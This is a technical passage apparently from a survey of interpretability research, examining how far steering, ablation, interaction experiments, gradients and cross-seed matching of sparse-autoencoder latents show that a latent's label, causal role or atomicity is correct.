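A steering effect is weaker evidence for a latent's label when steering takes the activations outside their usual range. *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) examines 29 latents related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. For all 29, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held up fairly well at steering factors between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply beyond that range. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reports that amplifying latents for refusal made a model more robust to harmful requests but also reduced its general abilities.

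The same steering coefficient can have a mild effect at one layer and a damaging one at another. *Look Before You Steer* scaled its steering to the length of the activations, so the same coefficient applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 as at layer 22. The text became incoherent at layer 24, which the paper attributes to the extra force. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) develops a theory of the trade-off between producing a concept and distorting the model's other predictions. It cites earlier work in which strong steering reduced a model's performance roughly as much as halving its pre-training compute.

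Lost performance is at least visible. Grant and colleagues describe a problem that is harder to notice, in which the intervention gives the expected answer by a route the network never normally takes. Their example is a small network with three ReLU units that chooses class A if any of them is active. Two kinds of input belong to class A and two to class B:

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
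|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The steering vector is the average for A minus the average for B, or (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). It turns both kinds of B into A, so steering appears to work perfectly. But after steering the first kind, only unit 3 is active, and no natural input activates that unit. This happens at an ordinary strength, exactly the difference between the two averages, so staying at moderate strengths reduces the risk of such hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

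In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily researchers could detect the problem. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using two tasks: making a verb agree with its subject and choosing between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell whether an intervention had depended on them.

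On the pronoun task, misleading successes were closer to natural activations than genuine ones were by two common measures of distance, although one might expect misleading interventions to push activations furthest from normal. Liu and Chen also used an optimiser to search for a direction that gave the right answer. On this task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, except where the researchers had designed each unit to stay within its normal range.

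In the same study, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in models without planted pathways depended heavily on units outside their normal range, even though some of the interventions were several times as strong as a natural difference. However, a check for such units can miss pathways whose units each stay within their normal range. When Liu and Chen planted pathways of this kind, the check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes. They also didn't test SAE latents. Hidden pathways are therefore probably not the usual explanation for successful steering, but nobody has ruled them out for a particular latent.

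### Side effects

Anthropic's 2024 study also measured the wider effects of steering with a latent, at steering strengths between −5 and 5. Many effects matched the latents' labels. Turning up a latent for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while an immigration latent changed them by only 3.9%. Steering with a "gender bias awareness" latent increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%, although Anthropic had no particular reason to expect it to affect age bias.

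Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a latent is active don't reliably predict its effects. There are at least two explanations for the abortion latent's side effect on immigration. The latent's direction might combine opposition to abortion with a more general conservative outlook, which would make it compound. Or it might represent only opposition to abortion, and later layers might add other conservative views, because people who write against abortion often also write against immigration. Both explanations predict the side effect, so it alone doesn't show that the latent is compound.

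A lack of side effects doesn't show that a latent is atomic, either. Steering with "blue square" should make a model talk about blue squares without changing what it says about immigration, but this specific effect comes from a latent with two parts, "blue" and "square". Side effects are most useful for correcting labels, since a monitor or safety measure based on "opposition to abortion" would need to account for the latent's effect on immigration. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, changing the prompt was about as specific as steering, so side effects aren't unique to SAEs.

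Some side effects may appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add a second input to their small network. The steered network still chooses A for some values of this input but switches to a third class, C, for others. An experimenter who tested only the first set of values would conclude that the intervention had no side effects. *What Can We Actually Steer* (2025) also cites work by Tan and others in which adding a concept's steering vector sometimes moved the model away from the concept.

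### Later layers can push back

The size of a steering effect depends on the later layers as well as on the latent. If those layers cancel 80% of an unusual change, a shift of 5 becomes a shift of 1. If they respond only above some threshold, a shift of 0.2 can make the difference between no effect and a large one. So a latent may be important even if steering it has a weak effect, and a strong effect doesn't show that the latent's direction accounts for most of the network's representation of the concept.

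Models can even recover from going off topic while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while boosting an unrelated latent on every token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while boosting a latent for body positions. The model started with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a much better explanation of probability.

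Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, while four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering had little effect and strong steering produced incoherent text.

The model may correct itself mostly in response to the off-topic text already in its answer, rather than because later layers detect an odd activation. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. But on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement after a restart, which suggests that something else also counteracts the steering. Setting 26 latents associated with self-correction to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%.

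The text a model generates can also amplify a latent's effect, as with the latent that might make a model reconsider its reasoning just by promoting the word "Wait". Measuring the effect on the next token, before the model has written anything, helps separate the latent's own contribution from the influence of the generated text.

### Which rival explanations steering can weaken

The best reply for steering is that these objections mostly apply to a single demonstration. Researchers can vary the strength, test hundreds of prompts and look for side effects. If a latent still produces its concept gradually, specifically and in many contexts, several other explanations become much less plausible:

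| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Any equally strong disturbance would do the same | Random directions that shift the output equally don't produce the concept |
| The latent only promotes one word | The effect appears in paraphrases and other languages |
| The latent mixes the concept with something unrelated | Other topics and abilities stay the same |
| The effect comes from extreme activations | It begins within the latent's natural range and grows smoothly |
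| The effect depends on a few convenient prompts | It recurs on prompts chosen in advance |

Successful steering can be strong evidence that the network reads the steered direction. Suppose a random disturbance would produce the concept in 5% of such experiments, while a direction that the network reads would do so in 90%. One success then multiplies the odds of the second explanation over the first by 18. But if success is 90% likely whether the latent is atomic or compound, a success doesn't change the relative odds of those two explanations.

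A specific steering effect is evidence against some compound latents. If a latent combined the Golden Gate Bridge with Arabic script, steering should produce some Arabic, and testing enough prompts would probably reveal it. Specificity is much weaker evidence against a compound whose parts belong together. Steering with a sum of "suspension bridge", "San Francisco" and "famous landmark" would produce text about all three, and everyone would say the label "Golden Gate Bridge" was right.

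Consistent effects are also weak evidence that a latent is unique. Another direction that contains enough of the same relevant component could pass every test in the table, perhaps at a different steering strength. Liu and Chen note that even an unnatural route to the right answer may be acceptable to someone who only wants to control the model's behaviour.

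## Which experiments could test atomicity?

Adding or ablating a whole latent changes all of its possible parts together, so it can't show whether the network uses them separately. To test atomicity, an experimenter has to propose what the parts are and then change one while keeping the others fixed.

### What the parts would have to do

If a "blue square" latent combines "blue" and "square", natural data should include blue things that aren't square and square things that aren't blue. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle also requires this. The condition excludes some decompositions that work arithmetically. For example, "blue" equals a sum of "blue square" and "blue rather than square", but an activation along "blue rather than square" would contain a negative amount of "square". No input produces such an activation if the network's features can't have negative strengths.

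The parts should also recur in other combinations. If colour and shape add up in the activations, a blue square minus a red square is the same vector as a blue circle minus a red circle, because the shape cancels in both. An experimenter can check this by averaging the activations for each of the four coloured shapes and comparing the two differences. The broccoli decomposition of the Golden Gate Bridge would fail a similar check, since there is no reason to expect "bridge minus broccoli" to appear anywhere else.

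Levinson offers some evidence of this kind for the latents that his training method splits. If an ordinary latent mixed several things, it should often be active together with several different latents of the new SAE. A latent that had only become narrower would not show this pattern. In his case studies, Levinson found that latents split into several, as expected. However, his evidence consists of co-occurrence and interpretability scores, so it doesn't show whether later layers use the pieces.

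Finally, interventions should be able to produce and remove each part's effect independently. If an experimenter removes "blue" from the activation for a blue square, the model should still report a square. The choice of combination matters because a network could look up each combination in a table. Replacing blue with red gives the activation for a red square, which the table already contains, so the network would answer correctly without reading the colour separately.

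A combination that never appeared in training is a better test, because a lookup table would have no entry for it. In a small network, researchers can leave green triangles out of the training data, build the activation from "green" and "triangle", and check whether the output includes both. In a language model, it is hard to know which combinations were missing from the training text. The edits that made GPT-2 associate Tokyo with French and the euro while keeping it in Japan come close to this test, since no real city fits that description.

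### Neither part, each alone, and both

A two-by-two design measures an output y four times on the same prompt: with neither part, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. The interaction is

y(both) − y(first) − y(second) + y(neither).

It is zero if the two effects simply add up. Three made-up networks show what can happen:

| How the output depends on the parts | Neither | Blue | Square | Both | Interaction |
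|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adds their strengths | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| It needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

We would expect an additive result from a network that reads the two parts separately and adds the results. But a network that reads only the direction b + s gives the same four numbers, because adding either part moves the activation one unit further along that direction. More generally, if the later layers are linear over the tested range, the effects of any two vectors add, including those of "broccoli" and "bridge minus broccoli".

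An interaction doesn't settle whether a feature is atomic either. The middle row could describe a network that has a "blue square" unit and nothing simpler, or one that detects colour and shape separately and combines them afterwards to decide whether a blue square is present. Any network that identifies blue squares correctly has to combine colour and shape somewhere.

Measuring two outputs, such as the model's answers about colour and shape, is more informative than measuring one. If adding "blue" changes only the colour answer and adding "square" changes only the shape answer, that is much better evidence for separate parts than the size of an interaction, because a network whose answers depend only on the sum b + s couldn't produce this pattern.

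The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the log-odds of a word are −4 with neither part, −2 with either one, and 0 with both. The effects add exactly on this scale, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, which give an interaction of 0.28. The experimenter therefore has to choose the scale beforehand, or the same data could support either conclusion.

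*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) applies the same logic to whole latents. It keeps or removes different subsets of an SAE's latents on each prompt, holds the rest of the activation fixed, and tests whether the latents' individual effects predict their joint effect. This matters for explaining a behaviour with several latents, but the test treats each latent as a unit and doesn't divide it.

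Components can also interact because one can replace another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with one of two names, using attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Three heads normally supply the right name. Ablating them reduced the model's preference for it by only 0.28, from 2.57, because backup heads took over. Ablating all eleven heads, including the backups, reduced it by 1.30, although their individual effects added up to only 0.67. This resembles the bottom row of the table, where ablating one part does nothing and ablating both removes the output. The interaction seems a poor reason to conclude that the heads are pieces of one indivisible unit.

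The opposite pattern appears in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model trained on biological data from individual cells. In an earlier study of the same model, ablating two latents from the same biological pathway together had less effect than the sum of the two single ablations in all 20 pairs. The new experiment covered triplets, ablating all seven combinations of one, two or three latents. The paper interprets the results as redundancy, but the joint effect would also be smaller if a computation needed both latents, because ablating either one would already stop it.

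### Single, joint and random steering

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) made the most thorough use of joint steering so far. They steered with a single latent, with several latents at once, and with random directions, each at a range of strengths. Their main model was Qwen3 1.7B, and they repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B and some of them on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts included questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" and unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe for tomato soup.

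They first varied the strength of one Qwen latent, which they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was active in text where the model denied having thoughts or feelings. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the latent's direction made disclaimers less common rather than more common. At a strength of 500, the share fell to 34.4% and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. But by their strictest measure, only 12 of 96 answers at that strength were free of repetitive text, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

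A cleaner example comes from Gemma, where subtracting the direction of a similar latent raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed as varied as before. A disclaimer still appeared in 61.1% of the answers, so most had both, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer.

These results show that a label can correctly describe a latent's ordinary activations but not the effects of steering with it, which matters for assessing causal relevance. They don't show that the latents are compound. A direction might contain two parts that take effect at different strengths, but later layers might instead respond differently to small and large amounts of a single feature.

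Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then combined the disclaimer latent with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Subtracting one of them at a strength of 500 left the recipes intact. Subtracting all three produced text formatted like a recipe but with nonsensical content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". They concluded that the latents can replace one another, but that the model needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content.

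Their controls rule out several simpler explanations. The three directions together have almost twice the length of one, so a fair comparison needs a stronger single latent:

| Intervention on Qwen | Answers with placeholder text |
|---|---|
| The three latents together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy latent alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 |
| 50 random directions, at double strength | 6 of 2,400 |

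The other sets of three latents often damaged the text, and one made over half of the answers break down into loops or fragments, but none produced this kind of placeholder. The failure therefore depends on which directions the experimenters subtract. The evidence that it also depends on subtracting them jointly is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the top two rows overlap slightly. On Llama, 20.8% of the answers to unrelated tasks broke down when three latents were subtracted, compared with 12.5% when one was subtracted at matched strength. These intervals also overlapped, and the text was about equally repetitive in both cases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the apparent benefit of joint steering in that comparison to its greater strength.

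Calling the latents "jointly necessary" also goes beyond what subtraction can show. Ablating all three on a recipe would be a better test of whether the model needs them. It might change very little, because the team chose these latents for being much more active on introspective answers than on recipes and other practical tasks.

The joint result is indirect evidence about atomicity. It suggests that steering the three latents together has effects that steering them one at a time doesn't produce, perhaps because they belong to a larger subspace, but it doesn't divide any one of them. The same grid would be more informative if it used the proposed parts of a single latent, such as Einstein's "German" and "scientist" meta-latents, instead of three whole latents. The random directions and other sets would then show whether an effect needs those particular parts.

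### One latent with many effects

A two-by-two experiment on a few prompts would be enough if a latent had the same effect on every input. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether latents do by ablating one at a time in Gemma 2 2B, on up to 64 inputs where the latent was active. For each input, they recorded the change in all the logits relative to the SAE's full reconstruction, so the reconstruction error couldn't affect the difference.

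They then compared the directions of these changes. If the latent always raised and lowered the same tokens in the same proportions, the average cosine similarity between the changes on different inputs would be 1. They also looked for looser patterns, such as changes that pointed either way along one line or stayed within a few dimensions.

They expected the answer to depend on what the latent does. One group of latents came from a test of facts about cities and their countries. Of the 10,632 latents in this group with enough data, only 25 had effects along one consistent direction. Depending on the SAE design, between 14% and 36% had effects that stayed within a few dimensions or showed a similarly loose structure. Most of the rest had effects that were diffuse or fitted no pattern.

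The other group came from tasks such as copying an earlier word or applying a made-up rule from the prompt. Across four tasks and three SAE designs, the team selected 239 latents, counting a latent once for each task it appeared in. Only three had a consistent direction, but the selected latents strongly affected performance. On one task, ablating nine of them lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average.

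A latent can be causally relevant without being a reliable steering direction, because a coherent effect doesn't have to change the output scores in the same way in every prompt. For example, a latent that helps a model copy an earlier word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another. If each change affects only its own token, the two changes have a cosine similarity of zero, even though the latent helps with copying both times.

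A latent can have inconsistent effects without being compound. Ablating a latent for France might affect "French" in a question about language and "euro" in one about currency, because later layers use the same feature to answer different questions. Conversely, a compound "blue square" latent might have very consistent effects. The study therefore provides evidence about causal relevance rather than atomicity, and that evidence comes from one layer of one model.

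If two parts of a latent have an interaction of 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the average is zero and the effects look additive. Experimenters should therefore calculate the interaction on each prompt before averaging. They should also measure an output that matches the latent's function. For a copying latent, that would be the score of whichever word is to be copied.

### Correlations and gradients

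With tens of thousands of latents, researchers can't test every combination, so they need a quick way to choose which ones to test. They often choose latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared such choices with the effects of interventions in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B.

Guo and colleagues' simplest example shows how a correlation can mislead. Suppose the two entries of an activation always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the two entries never differ. They prove more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which the observed ones don't vary, the observations are compatible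 with an effect of any size and either sign, unless we assume more about how the network responds.

A gradient provides the missing information. For an output F and a direction d, the effect of adding a small amount α is approximately

αd · ∇F(x),

where ∇F(x) lists how sensitive the output is to each entry of the activation. Calculating it takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. For single-latent ablations that changed the output, this method predicted whether the change was up or down in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which predicts the change from the correlation, managed 17% to 35%.

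Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, which makes the probe's result look worse than a coin toss. The probe read only the last token of each prompt, so it predicted no change whenever a latent was active only on earlier tokens. This was common in GPT-2 and the Gemma models. The comparison still shows that a latent's correlation with a behaviour poorly predicts the effect of ablating it. When Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent ranked first on a more elaborate correlation-based score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

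The gradient method is a local approximation. It usually got the direction of the steering effect right, even at the latent's maximum observed activation, but at five times that strength its estimate was off by more than half of the real effect for most latents. It would therefore be a poor guide to strong interventions like the Golden Gate Bridge clamp.

All of this concerns causal relevance. Guo and colleagues themselves say that whether a latent is necessary, sufficient or the only mechanism for a behaviour is a broader question. The gradient method also can't test atomicity by itself. If d is the sum of m₁ and m₂, then

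d · ∇F(x) = m₁ · ∇F(x) + m₂ · ∇F(x).

The effects that gradients predict for the parts always add up to the predicted effect of the whole, however the later layers combine the parts. To find an interaction, an experimenter has to actually change the parts or measure how the gradient along one part changes once the other is present. Gradients are still useful for choosing which parts to test, especially if they show that one part affects the colour answer and the other affects the shape answer.

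### Ablating a latent's match in another SAE

If a latent belongs to the network rather than to one training run, an SAE trained from a different seed should contain a latent whose ablation has the same effect. Karl Li tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* on vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. He matched each latent with one in each of the other four SAEs by the similarity of their decoder directions, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

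For each pair, he ablated the first latent and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. He separately ablated its match and recorded the change δ′. The error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over images that he had not used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match with exactly half the effect in the same direction just passes. So does a match with an equally large effect about 29 degrees away, while one with no effect has an error of 1.

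| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | With a weighted sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,852 |

The passes are very unlikely to be due to chance. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. In a third control, which used SAEs trained on random noise with the same overall statistics as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed.

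Similar directions were not enough for a pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with similar encoder rows and decoder directions failed. Two latents can add the same direction but respond to different parts of an image. To measure this, Li compared what the two latents add at the edited layer, where the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the latents' activity across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With identical directions and equal strengths, an activity similarity of 0.8 still gives an error of 0.4. This calculation takes less compute and predicted nearly all the outcomes, but it can miss differences that later layers amplify. For one pair, the error grew from 0.178 at the edited layer to 0.451 at the output.

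Some latents might fail because the other SAE splits the same content among several latents. So Li tried to reproduce each ablation with up to eight latents from the other SAE, and then with a weighted sum of all of them. Groups of up to eight raised the number of passing pairs by at most five in any setting, so simple splitting explains few of the failures. The weighted sums added between 41 and 62 passing pairs (last column of the table).

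This tests uniqueness more strictly than comparing directions does. It also works when effects vary from input to input, because it compares the two ablations on the same images. But it doesn't test atomicity, because a compound latent that both SAEs had learned would pass too. Even a successful replacement built from several latents would only show that another dictionary can describe the same change.

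The percentages may not carry over to language models. An image encoder produces its whole output at once, while a language model writes one token after another, so a small difference in an ablation's effect could grow as the text continues. The SAEs were also narrower than is usual in language-model research, and those at layer 6 of DINOv2 had 552 latents active at a time, far more than most published SAEs for language models. That setting had the lowest pass rate, but it also had the most layers after the edit, so the experiment can't show whether the number of active latents or the number of later layers mattered. The method should still transfer. A team could ablate matched latents in two SAEs for the same language model and compare the changes in its next-token scores, before the model has written anything.
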